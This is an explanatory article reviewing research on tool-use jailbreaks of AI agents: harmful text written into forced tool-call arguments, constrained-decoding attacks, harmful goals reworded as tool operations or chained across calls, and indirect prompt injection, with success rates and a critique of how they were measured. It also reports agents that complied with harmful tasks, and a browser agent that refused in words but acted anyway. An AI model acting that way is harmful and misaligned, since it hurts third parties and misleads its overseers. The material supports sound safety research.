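# Tool-use jailbreaks: how AI agents pass harmful content through tool calls, files and summaries

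## Agents, tool calls and refusals

A tool-use jailbreak gets an AI agent to do harmful work by passing the request, or the answer, through the agent's tools. Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as writing a convincing phishing email. A model usually refuses such a request when a user types it into a chat window, but it sometimes complies when the request arrives as a file to edit, a document to summarise or a field to fill in.

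An agent is a language model with tools it can call and a program that feeds the results back to it until the task ends. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by the steps they take between producing text and finishing a task. An agent gathers what it needs, acts, checks the result and adjusts, whereas a plain model answers in one pass.

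An office agent might have three tools, for reading files, writing files and sending messages. A user might ask it to read the minutes of Tuesday's meeting, save a short summary and send that summary to the team.

### One tool call in four steps

*The Dark Side of Function Calling* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) and Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* both divide a tool call into four steps. OpenAI's *Function calling* lists five, only because it counts sending the result back as a separate step.

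First, someone defines the tools. In the format that Anthropic's *Define tools* describes, a definition has a name, a plain-language description and a list of the arguments that the tool takes. The office agent's writing tool would take a file name and a text. The provider then adds these definitions to the prompt. Anthropic builds a special system prompt from them (a system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation), and OpenAI inserts them into the system message. The model receives the tool's description but not its code, so it has no direct way to check that the tool matches its description.

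Second, the model writes a tool call, also known as a function call, which is a structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The office agent's first call names the reading tool and gives the file name of the minutes. Arguments differ in how much they can carry. A weather tool may take only a city and one of two temperature units, which leaves little room for other content. OpenAI also gives the example of an email tool that takes a recipient and a body, and the body can be any text. Its "custom tools" accept a single free-text string with no set structure. Providers offer strict modes that ensure a call has all its required fields and the right type of value in each, but these modes don't restrict what a free-text field can contain.

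Third, the tool runs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application reads the call, executes the matching code and collects the output. A few tools, such as web search, run on the provider's servers, where several rounds of searching and reading can happen before the application receives a response.

Fourth, the output goes back to the model as a new message, and the model either answers the user or makes another call. Applications usually write this as a loop that continues for as long as the model keeps asking for tools. The office agent goes round it three times:

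1. It calls the reading tool and gets the minutes back.
2. It calls the writing tool with the whole summary as an argument, and gets back a confirmation.
3. It calls the message tool with the summary again, and gets back another confirmation.

Then it replies in the chat with a single sentence telling the user that the team has the summary. The summary the user wanted is in two tool-call arguments and a file.

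### Leaving the call to the model, or forcing it

Each request to a model can include a setting that controls whether the model calls a tool. Providers use different names for this setting, but its effects are largely the same.

| Effect | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model may call a tool or answer in text | auto | auto | AUTO or VALIDATED |
| The model must call some tool | any | required | ANY |
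| The model must call one particular tool | tool | forced function | ANY, with a single permitted tool |
| The model cannot call tools | none | none | NONE |

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* says that, under the automatic setting, its models tend to call a tool when the request fits the tool's description and they don't already have the answer. It adds that a line in the system prompt can change when they do so. An instruction to always call a tool first makes calls more frequent without strictly requiring them.

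Some models support forced tool calls, in which Anthropic writes the start of the model's reply in advance so that it begins inside the call. The model gives no explanation before the call, even if the user asks for one, and it skips the reasoning that recent models write before they answer. This removes the usual place for a refusal. The model could still write a refusal into the call's argument or leave the field nearly empty, but it would be refusing in a field meant for content.

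Several of Anthropic's newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, return an error when a developer tries to force a tool call, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 still allow it. An attack that depends on forced calls may therefore work on one model and be impossible on its successor, regardless of either model's refusal training.

Findings from tests with programming access to a model also may not apply to someone who only has a finished product. A person using a finished office agent can type messages and supply files, while someone with programming access to the underlying model writes the tool definitions, chooses the call setting and sends back the tool results, which need not come from a real tool. In Anthropic's weather example, the "lookup" is a line of fixed text, used to keep the demonstration short, and the model receives it in the same form as a real reading.

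### What refusal training teaches

According to Wu and colleagues, the most common way to teach a model to refuse uses human preferences. Annotators compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. If annotators prefer a polite refusal to a set of weapon instructions, the model becomes more likely to refuse when someone asks for such instructions. Some developers also tie the reward to written rules.

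Developers could also apply this training method to tool calls, scoring them in the same way as replies, and some presumably do. But the method typically produces a short written refusal, and tests have also focused on replies. Wu and colleagues observed in 2024 that jailbreak research had mostly focused on chat, and they knew of no earlier work that had exposed the jailbreak risk in function calling. The field has grown a lot since then, and Shahriar and colleagues, who reviewed 274 papers, report that a model's safety training does not reliably carry over when it is given tools.

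In chat, a model refuses by withholding the requested text. An agent's response can contain both prose and a tool call, so the agent can refuse in the prose and still carry out the request through the tool call. Interfaces have started to reflect this. Anthropic lists "refusal" as a reason for the agent loop to stop, separate from the ordinary end of an answer, so an application can detect a refusal without interpreting the model's wording.

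### Jailbreaks and the attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safety training would have it refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put this in formal terms. Start from a plainly harmful request $P$. An attack either rewrites $P$, for example by encoding it, or changes the system's configuration, for example its system prompt. (With an agent, tool definitions and call settings are naturally part of the configuration too.) The model returns a response $R$. A judge $J$ looks at $R$ beside the original $P$ and gives 1 if the response meets the criteria for success, 0 if it does not. Over $n$ requests with one try each, the attack success rate is the share of ones:

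$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

The formula is trivial. Most of the trouble is in $J$ and in the words "one try each".

The judge may be a person, another language model with grading instructions, or a small program that searches the response for stock phrases. Researchers want to know whether the response really does what the policy forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues treat that as the verdict of an ideal "oracle" and the judge as a stand-in for it, often a poor one. Judges can make new kinds of errors when they score agents. Suppose the office agent writes a phishing email to a file and then apologises in chat. A phrase-matching judge that reads only the chat answer will record a refusal, while a judge that opens the file will record a successful jailbreak. A judge that counts every completed file as harmful will make the opposite error when the file contains only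 a refusal. Where the harm lies in an action, a program can check the log of calls against a rule that researchers fixed beforehand. The score then doesn't depend on opinion, but the check catches only what the rule covers.

The number of tries can change the success rate just as much. Many studies attack each request several times and count a success if any attempt works. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of single tries. If every request has the same 10% chance on each try, and the tries are independent, ten tries will succeed on about 65% of requests (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If instead the attack always works on one request in ten and never on the others, ten tries will still succeed on only 10%. The single-try rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed.

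Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless responses as successful attacks, and the same judge both picks the best of fifty responses and rules on it, an attack that never obtains harmful content still scores about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing rates with different definitions to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. An attack success rate should be reported with its judge and number of tries, because two rates that differ in either do not show which model is safer.

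### Two attackers

So far the attacker has been the user, who tries to get something forbidden from the model. Agents can also be attacked by someone who may never interact with them directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for this case in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was also the person prompting the model, but they pointed out that once a model retrieves web pages, emails or documents, an outsider can plant instructions in that material for someone else's model to read. The model receives the user's instructions and the retrieved text as one stream of language, which blurs the line between instructions and data.

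Either attack can reach the office agent through the same reading tool. If a stranger sends the user a document with a hidden instruction to forward the user's files, and the agent obeys, that is indirect prompt injection, and it harms the user. If the user puts a forbidden request into a document and asks the agent to carry it out, that is a jailbreak, in which the user gets what they wanted and any harm falls on someone else.

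Injection and jailbreaking differ in whose interest the instruction serves, not in the channel it arrives through. Greshake and colleagues describe people who copy text from a web page and paste it into a chatbot without noticing the instructions hidden in it. This is still injection, because the instructions serve the owner of the web page even though they arrive in the user's own message. A remedy for one attack can therefore miss the other. An agent that ignores every instruction it finds in a file protects its user from strangers, but this does much less against a user who openly asks it to polish, translate or complete what the file contains.

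In a tool-use jailbreak, the attacker is the user. The large literature on prompt injection uses overlapping terms. Greshake and colleagues, for example, also use "prompt injection" for malicious users who get around content restrictions. A reported success rate for "attacks on agents" may therefore refer to attacks by users or by third parties.

### Where content can pass outside the chat answer

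The office agent's chat answers show very little of its work, and harmful content can pass through the rest in several ways.

Tool-call arguments are the most direct route for harmful content. A message body or the text of a new file can be as long as any chat answer, and the model generates it in the same way but places it in a field of the tool call. A safety filter that screens the chat answer will miss this text unless the developer also applies the filter to arguments.

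Harmful content can reach the model through files that the agent reads. The user may type only a bland request, such as "finish the document in my folder", while the document contains the part that the model would have refused. That part reaches the model only after it has accepted the task and made its first tool call, and it arrives as a tool result.

An agent can pass harmful content out through the files it writes, even when its chat reply may give only a file name. The files remain after the session ends, so a later session, or another agent with access to the same folder, can open them and build on them with no record of the request that produced them.

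Summaries are the least obvious route, because summarising is an ordinary request. If the source document is harmful, a faithful summary can keep the harmful part and drop the rest. Shahriar and colleagues describe systems in which one agent plans, others execute, and the agents pass messages to each other. In such a system, one agent's summary becomes the next agent's instructions, and the second agent may never see the source document.

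## Harmful text written into tool-call arguments

A model writes a tool-call argument the same way it writes a chat answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Software then sends the chat answer to the user and the argument to the application, so a phishing email written into an argument may never appear in the chat.

The provider returns the argument at the second of the four steps, before any tool has run, so someone with API access can collect the text even if the tool doesn't work.

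*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) tested three features that were then new for developers using GPT-4: fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples), function calling, and retrieval from uploaded documents. All the attempts to get past GPT-4's refusals through function calling failed. Wu and colleagues later pointed out that these attempts had put the harmful request into the argument and then looked for the answer in the model's last message. This probably explains the failure, because that message is ordinary chat text, where refusal training has had the most attention.

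### The 2024 experiment

In July 2024, Wu and colleagues examined the text that models write into tool-call arguments. They took 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, designed one tool, and forced each of six models to call it. GPT-4 judged whether each result was a jailbreak. Averaging their per-model results gives a success rate of 85% with one try and 97% within five tries. Single-try rates ranged from 58% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 98% for Mixtral 8x7B, the only open model. Gemini's rate rose to 86% within five tries.

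The attack on Gemini also worked unevenly across requests. If every request had the same 58% chance of success on each try, and the tries were independent, five tries should have succeeded on nearly 99% of the 50 requests, with fewer than one expected to fail every time. In fact, seven requests failed on all five tries. Some requests were evidently much harder to get through than others, and a sixth or seventh try might have added little.

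For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran three older attacks that disguise a request as a programming exercise. Their average success rates were 72%, 41% and 39%. With five tries, the tool-call attack beat all three on every model. With one try, it did worse than the best of them against GPT-4o (80% versus 92%) and tied with it against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one tool design, and they report that other people were already circulating variants. A different design could succeed more or less often. The results show that the route existed in all six models, but they are a poor guide to how often a typical attempt would succeed. The judge, a version of GPT-4, was also one of the six targets, so it graded its own output. This probably had little effect on the overall results, since the attack's success rates against it (88% and 100%) were close to those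 for the other models.

### Forced calls, chat and free choice

Wu and colleagues proposed two main reasons why models that refuse such requests in chat wrote the answers into an argument. Developers may have given tool calls less safety training than chat, and a forced call may leave the model no way to refuse. They tested these ideas on three models in two variants of the experiment. In one, they moved the attack text, including the tool description, into an ordinary chat message. In the other, they kept the tool but let the model decide whether to call it.

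| Model | Call forced | Same text in chat | Call left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 12% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 0% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 4% | 32% |

The attack worked far less often in chat than in a forced tool call. Because the same words mostly failed in chat, the wording alone doesn't explain the attack's success. Moving to chat changed where the model wrote its answer and also gave it back the option of refusing. Wu and colleagues took the drop as confirmation that tool-call arguments have had less safety training, but either change could have caused it.

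The last column helps separate the two explanations, because there the model still has the tool but isn't forced to call it. GPT-4o's compliance drops from 98% to 2%, or one request in 50, compared with six in chat. That difference is too small to conclude that GPT-4o was safer with the tool than without it, but it does indicate that the whole effect in GPT-4o comes from losing the option to refuse, not from weaker training on arguments.

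Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro seem to differ from the other models in that they complied more often through tool calls than in chat, even when they were free to decline. Claude complied with 17 of the 50 requests, compared with none in chat, and Gemini complied with 16, compared with two in chat. Forcing the call was still the larger part of the problem, as it was for the other models, since giving them the choice lowered compliance by 64 percentage points for Claude and 54 for Gemini. With only 50 requests, the exact rates are uncertain (34% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 48%), but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 17 and none.

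Less safety training is one explanation for that remainder. Wu and colleagues noticed that models tend to write short arguments and suspected that the tool calls in the training data were short too. If so, the models had seen few long texts in tool-call arguments, and presumably few refusals there either.

The experiment does not rule out that the location of the request, rather than the location of the answer, explains the result. The harmful request was in the tool definition in the tool version and in the user's message in the chat version. Providers place tool definitions in or beside the system prompt, which models learn to treat as having more authority than a user's message. A model might therefore follow a request in a tool definition more readily, wherever it writes the answer. Wu and colleagues moved the request and the answer together, so testing this explanation would require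 moving them separately.

### Filters and arguments

A third cause lay outside the models, in the safety filter that screened inputs and outputs on Google's interface to Gemini 1.5 Pro. When Wu and colleagues ran two of the older attacks, the filter stopped 34% and 30% of the harmful requests, but it stopped none from the tool-call attack. They treat this as a secondary cause because a filter does not change how readily the model itself complies. However, the filter's failure to stop the tool-call attack accounts for part of that attack's lead over the older ones on Gemini.

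That observation dates from 2024, and Google may since have extended the filter to arguments. A filter that checks arguments must still recognise harmful content in them. In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models through Iterative Tool-Disguised Attacks via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two safety classifiers, Llama Guard and ShieldLM, on responses that their own tool-based attack had drawn from DeepSeek-V3. The responses were still in tool-call form, and the classifiers flagged 18% and 15% of them as unsafe, respectively. For two older attacks that don't use tools, both classifiers flagged more than 90% of responses.

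Wang and colleagues attribute the low figures to the tool-call format. The format may well have contributed, but two plain-text attacks also got low figures from the same classifiers (35% and 7% for one attack, 23% and 11% for the other). Many of the responses were also only partly harmful, so the classifiers may have been right to let some through.

### What happens on newer models

The best evidence on whether the 2024 attack still works is *Beyond the Prompt* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026), which reran it on six commercial models from five companies. The tests used two collections of harmful requests, SafeBench-Tiny (50 requests) and JailbreakBench (100). A language model graded each response from 0 to 100, and a score of 60 or more, the level the grading rules call comprehensive help, counted as a success. On average, the attack succeeded on 72% of SafeBench-Tiny requests and 74%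 of JailbreakBench requests.

Liu and colleagues also built a stronger attack that uses the tool interface and can run over several exchanges. They tested it with and without tools on the smaller collection.

| Model | 2024 attack, 50 requests | 2024 attack, 100 requests | 2026 attack with tools | 2026 attack without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 59% | 100% | 76% |
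| Qwen3-Max | 88% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 86% | 100% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 5% | 98% | 0% |

GPT-4o, which appears in both studies, scored 98% in 2024 and 90% and 98% in the rerun, so the new judge and requests do not seem much stricter than the old ones. The low figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are therefore probably a real improvement on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also scored 98%. GPT-5.4 improved less on GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent model, is as vulnerable to the two-year-old attack as any model tested in 2024, so the developer seems to matter more than the release date.

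The last two columns are the cleanest test so far of what the tool interface adds. Liu and colleagues ran the attack as plain conversation, removing only the function calling and keeping the pretext, examples and exchanges. Average success fell from 99.67% to 70%. The gap was wider when they limited every attempt to a single exchange, with success at 92% with tools and 42% without.

These averages cover very different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant in plain conversation, where it complied with no requests, but it complied with 98% when the attack used tools, the largest gap of any model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash complied almost always in either case, so tools could add little. Qwen3-Max looks similar to DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the table, but in single exchanges its compliance fell from 98% to 50% when the tools were removed. A model's compliance in chat is therefore a poor predictor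 of its compliance with tools.

The 2026 attack also differs from the 2024 one in that the tested models could decline the call and answer in words, which Liu and colleagues counted as a failed turn. The 2024 results suggest that a provider could remove most of the problem by no longer allowing forced calls, but that change alone would probably not have stopped the 2026 attack.

Liu and colleagues offer a possible reason, based on tracing how the software for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model they could run themselves, assembles the full prompt. A harmful request in chat arrives as a user message, which ranks below the safety rules in the system part of the prompt. Tool definitions, which an attacker may have written, go into the system part alongside those rules. The rules for using the tool can then compete with the rules for refusing. This is the second explanation for the 2024 remainder,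 with evidence from one model. But Liu and colleagues only observed the layout. They did not move the definitions to see whether refusals came back, and they caution that commercial models may work differently.

The grading deserves some trust because it was checked against a second judge and human raters. The main judge was GPT-5.4-Nano, a model related to one of the targets. The second judge, a classifier built for the HarmBench safety benchmark, put the average for the 2024 attack at 75% and 71%, close to the main judge's 72% and 74%. The two judges disagreed more on one attack that works by wording alone, for which the main judge's average on the smaller collection was 94% and the second judge's was 59%. Three human raters also scored responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave the new attack 97%, compared with the main judge's 98%. They used the main judge's grading rules, so their scores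 could show whether it applied the rules properly, but not whether the rules were right. They did not rate the rerun of the 2024 attack.

Each attack also stopped at the first response the judge marked as successful, so the judge had several chances per request to mistake a failed attempt for a success. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5 on JailbreakBench, the 2024 attack used almost five tries per request and scored only 5%. Even if all of those successes were mistakes, the judge would have been wrong on only about 1% of that model's responses. It may err more often on half-compliant answers, which are harder to grade than plain refusals.

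### Fewer refusals, but how much harm?

A success rate counts every response above the threshold equally. Wang and colleagues reported refusals and harm separately, and found that the tool-based attack changed them by different amounts. They tested three open-weight models (whose files anyone can download), DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, on two collections of harmful questions. The models refused between 42% and 100% of the time when asked directly, and between 0% and 36% of the time under the attack.

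The harm scores rose much less. The main judge splits each harmful question into weighted parts, checks how well the response answers each part, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 1. Responses to direct questions scored between 0 and 0.14. The attack raised this to between 0.38 and 0.56, so a typical response still fell well short of a full answer. One older attack on DeepSeek-V3 got no refusals on one collection, which would be a 100% success rate if every non-refusal counted as a success, but its harm score was only 0.26.

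Even these scores may be generous. The attack used the same judge to steer its attempts towards more harmful answers, and an attack that works towards a particular judge will tend to look better to that judge. A separate scoring method gave results between 0.30 and 0.64, which is at least the same region. GPT-OSS-120B, whose developers trained it to reason about safety before answering, held out best. It still went from refusing nearly everything to refusing about a third of the time. (Wang and colleagues believed that they were the first to use tool calling for jailbreaks, but Wu and colleagues had done so about eighteen months earlier.)

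Liu and colleagues found something similar when they raised their own pass mark from 60 to 100. The success rate fell for every model, most steeply between 80 and 100. A success rate near 100% at the lower pass mark means that the model nearly always gave substantial help, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model gave the worst answer it could.

### Output forced into a fixed format

A strict output format can prevent refusals more thoroughly than a forced call can. Developers often need a model's output to fit an exact format, such as one of three labels or a record with a city and a temperature, so that another program can read it. Many systems guarantee this with constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only tokens that fit the format.

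At each step a language model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$. Normally the system turns all the scores into probabilities and picks a token from among them. Constrained decoding first works out the set $A$ of tokens that the format allows at that point, and gives every other token a probability of zero:

$$p(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in A} e^{z_j}} \ \text{ if } i \in A, \qquad p(i) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

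Suppose a model would begin its reply with a refusal 99% of the time and with something that fits the required format 1% of the time. If the format doesn't allow a refusal, the model will begin with something that fits the format 100% of the time, even though its scores at that step are unchanged. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) explains that the method changes only the set of possible outputs, not the prompt or the model's parameters.

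Most formats leave room for a refusal. In a forced call, a model can still write one in a free-text field, as some models in the 2024 experiment did once Wu and colleagues added a warning. A narrower format may not allow that. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks through the output format succeeded on 94.3% to 99.5% of requests against four leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-4o as the judge.

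The GPT-4o result from 2024 fits this account. The model still tended to refuse, as the 2% rate under free choice shows, but the interface gave it no ordinary way to do so. More of the usual refusal training would do little for a model in that position, because such training raises the score of an output that the system has already ruled out. The same mechanism can also improve safety, depending on who sets the format. According to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, most earlier safety research on constrained decoding used it to hold models to safety rules.

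### Who can use this route

All of these attacks require control over something that ordinary users of a finished product rarely touch, such as the tool definitions or the output format. Liu and colleagues, who state this most plainly, assume the attacker is a developer or other customer with programming access, and they exclude applications that keep the tool definitions on their own servers. The available controls also vary by provider. Zhang and colleagues left Anthropic's models out of their tests because Anthropic's public interface did not then offer the format control their attack needs.

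Users can sometimes act as developers, because OpenAI lets people build custom versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs, and connect them to outside tools. Wu and colleagues built a GPT whose tool carried their attack, and it succeeded on all 50 requests. They also got GPT-4o to repeat the harmful tool-call argument in its final answer, where a person without any programming skill could read it. This worked for 80% of requests in one try and 96% in five.

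The office agent's user has only the tools that came with the agent, without the developer's access or a custom tool. Liu and colleagues ran no real tools and do not claim to have compromised a working agent, so their success rates do not apply to someone who asks an existing agent to do something harmful.

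## Harmful tasks given as tool operations

A user can ask an agent to do harmful work with its tools. Suppose someone wants to harass a former colleague. A chatbot can only write the abuse or give advice. With an office agent, the user could split the same aim into a list of tasks: find an address in the contacts file, write a message, send it, and send another tomorrow. The agent is meant to find addresses and send messages, so each task looks like the rest of its work.

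When a user moves a request from chat to tools, the model responds with tool calls instead of text. The user may also reword the request to name the operations without their purpose. Only this rewording hides anything from the model, so if the model refuses less often even when the user states the aim openly, something other than concealment must explain the drop.

### Openly harmful tasks

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, October 2024) contains 110 agent tasks whose harmful aim is plain from the request. The tasks cover 11 kinds of harm, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and each comes in four versions. Each task needs two to eight different tools, usually called in a set order, with the result of one call used in the next. The tools are harmless stand-ins. The email tool, for example, returns a confirmation but sends nothing.

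Each run gets a harm score and a refusal score. The harm score measures how much of the task the agent completed. Most of it comes from fixed checks on the tool calls, such as whether a payment used the right card number. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is convincing. A separate judge decides whether the agent refused. Comparing the two scores helps identify jailbreaks that stop a model from refusing but leave it too incoherent to finish the task.

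Several models complied with harmful tasks without a jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 refused 1% of the tasks and had a harm score of 82%. GPT-4o mini refused 22%, GPT-4o 49%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 78% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85%. The system prompt told the agents to call every tool they needed and not to ask the user questions, which may have encouraged them to comply.

To compare agents with chatbots, Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of the tasks as similar requests that a model could answer without tools. GPT-4o refused 73% of the chat versions and 50% of the agent versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95% and 89%. These percentages all fit a total of 44 tasks, so the gap is probably ten tasks for GPT-4o and only three for Claude.

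A jailbreak template written for chat also worked on agents after minor changes. It cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate from 85% to 17% and raised its harm score from 13.5% to 68.7%. When Claude complied, it scored 82%, the same as on harmless versions of the tasks, so the jailbreak did not make it less competent.

Forced calls reduced refusals much less on AgentHarm than in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests. Claude's refusals fell only from 85% to 80%, and GPT-4o's from 49% to 41%. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. In the earlier experiment, a single argument held the whole harmful answer, so the model had completed the task before it could refuse. An AgentHarm task takes several calls, and a model can stop after the first.

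Even so, Claude's harm score doubled, from 13.5% to 26.9%. If $r$ is the share of runs that the judge marked as refusals, the average harm score $H$ is

$$H = (1-r)\,h_{\text{complied}} + r\,h_{\text{refused}}$$

where the two $h$ terms are the average scores in each group of runs. Andriushchenko and colleagues report everything except the last term, so it can be worked out. Without forcing, the refused runs added nothing to Claude's score (0.148 × 91.0% is already 13.5%). With forcing, the runs without a refusal contributed 17.2 points (0.197 × 87.5%), and the refused runs contributed the other 9.7. Most of the increase therefore came from runs in which Claude carried out part of the task and the judge still recorded a refusal. Those calls may have done little harm, since the first step of a task is often just a search, but the refusal rate alone would have missed them.

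### From chatbot to browser agent

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap for agents that operate a web browser. Its test collection, BrowserART, first appeared in October 2024 and contains 100 harmful behaviours, each with a chat version and a browser version. In 47 of these, the agent has to write harmful text and then send or post it. In the other 53, the agent causes harm through its actions on a website, such as repeatedly clicking an advertisement to run up false charges. Most tests used imitation websites, which kept the agents away from real users.

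With no jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the behaviours as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. When people rewrote the requests to make them more persuasive, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100, and an agent built on o1-preview, an early reasoning model, attempted 63. Kumar and colleagues scored whether the agent tried to follow the harmful instruction, whether or not it succeeded.

The 62-point gap also reflects the combined effect of several changes. As a browser agent, GPT-4o had a different system prompt, a list of possible actions, web pages to read and a loop that kept it working. The browser requests contained extra details, such as a recipient, so that the agent could finish without asking questions.

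Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, tried to separate them. They started with GPT-4o alone and added the parts of a web agent one at a time, running ten harmful requests three times each. Human graders counted a response as a clear refusal only if the model declined and stopped.

| Set-up | Clear refusals | Runs out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
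| GPT-4o alone | 100% | 30 |
| With the user's goal also in the system prompt | 93.3% | 28 |
| With actions chosen one step at a time as well | 73.3% | 22 |
| With a record of past actions and web pages as well (the full agent) | 53.3% | 16 |

The full agent completed the harmful task in a third of its runs. The overall fall in refusals is probably real, but the effects of the individual steps are much less certain. Only two runs out of 30 support Chiang and colleagues' claim that putting the goal in the system prompt significantly increases jailbreaks, and both could have come from the same request.

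The parts also interact. Giving the model a list of actions made no difference when the goal was only in the user's message. When the goal was also in the system prompt, clear refusals fell to 83% if the model planned all its actions in advance and to 73% if it chose them one at a time. Chiang and colleagues suggest that a model choosing one click at a time may lose track of the clicks' combined effect. This is plausible, but the two ways of planning differed by only three runs.

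On real websites, the full agent clearly refused in 10% of runs, and in another 23% it refused in words but acted anyway. It completed only 3% of the harmful tasks, compared with 33% on the imitation sites. Real pages were often too complicated for it. Tests on imitation sites may therefore overstate how much harm such an agent could do and understate how often it would attempt harmful tasks. The low completion rate offers little reassurance about newer agents, which may well handle pages that GPT-4o could not in early 2025.

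### Requests reworded as operations

The wording of the request is easier to isolate than the parts of an agent. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compares 1,040 matched pairs of requests across 13 kinds of harm. Both requests in a pair have the same harmful aim, but one states it directly and the other expresses it as a set of tool operations. The tests gave these refusal rates when the models were primed to act as agents:

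| Model | Aim stated directly | Expressed as tool operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 85.2% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 69.9% |

The new wording reduced GPT-OSS-20b's refusals by almost half and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about an eighth. Claude's smaller drop is still well beyond chance under McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where a model treated both versions alike and checks whether the rest lean one way. For Claude, about 112 more pairs went from refusal to compliance than the reverse. However, the 1,040 pairs seem to be expansions of a smaller set of seed requests, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

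Fraud and discrimination were among the kinds of harm most affected, with models complying with more than half of the reworded requests. Models still refused hate speech requests at high rates, probably because the harm is in the text itself. The text has to be written out in a tool call's argument, and dividing the task into more operations doesn't make it less hateful. Fraud, by contrast, may consist of ordinary operations such as opening an account, entering a name and moving money, and discrimination can be a database query that filters job applicants by a particular attribute.

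A language model checked the pairs and found that at least 98.9% had the same meaning, but the harm may still have been more obvious in one version than the other. The checking model saw both requests, while the tested model saw only one. The study describes its rewording as breaking a harmful aim into "apparently legitimate API calls", so the tested model may not have recognised the aim in some of the requests it no longer refused. In others, it may have recognised the aim but been more willing to act on it through tools. The paired results can't be used to separate these two explanations.

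An agent's own software can also reword a harmful request. The web agent that Chiang and colleagues tested paraphrases the user's goal before passing it to the model that acts on it. When they turned this step off, clear refusals rose from 53% to 67%, or four more runs out of 30. They observed that the paraphrase sometimes put a harmful request in milder terms and sometimes added details the user hadn't supplied.

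Something similar can happen when one model plans a task and another executes it, because the executor receives a list of operations instead of the user's words. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Lifei Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for GPT, this arrangement had almost no overall effect on compliance because two effects cancelled out. The rewording made compliance more likely, but the planner refused some requests before they reached the executor. A developer who switched to a less cautious planner might lose those refusals while the rewording still made compliance more likely.

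### Harm spread over several calls

A user can also split a harmful task across several messages, so that no single message contains all of it. *STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining; Li, He and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of attack. One language model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last is harmful. Another runs the chain in a simulated environment and repairs any calls that fail, and a third writes innocent-sounding user messages to accompany the early calls. A fourth then has up to three messages to get the agent under test to make the last call.

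Li and colleagues built 483 cases in this way, in settings such as banking, travel and office work, and tested them on eight models. The average success rate was 80% after the first message and 91% after the third. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 87% to 93%. Only Magistral Small was below 90% after three messages, at 78%. This seems to be due to limited ability more than caution, since it refused no more than about 3% of the time. No model's refusal rate exceeded 3.5%.

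These figures cover only the last step of each attack. Li and colleagues wrote the earlier exchanges into the agent's conversation history, as if it had already made the harmless calls. An agent would probably have refused few of those calls, but it might have made mistakes, so an attack run from the beginning could succeed less often. GPT-4.1 was the attacker, the judge and one of the targets.

A safety check that examines each call on its own can't reliably stop such an attack, because the harm also depends on the state of the user's files, accounts and messages when the agent makes the call. For example, deleting a file is harmless if there is another copy and destructive if there isn't. The call is identical in both cases, so the check must either allow both deletions or block both. Telling them apart would require access to the earlier calls or the current state.

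BrowserART contains a simpler example. One attempt to log in to an account is normal, but a long series of guesses is an attack, so Kumar and colleagues classed the behaviour as harmful only after more than three attempts. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a framework from the AI security company Irregular, likewise treats safeguards on individual requests as necessary but not sufficient.

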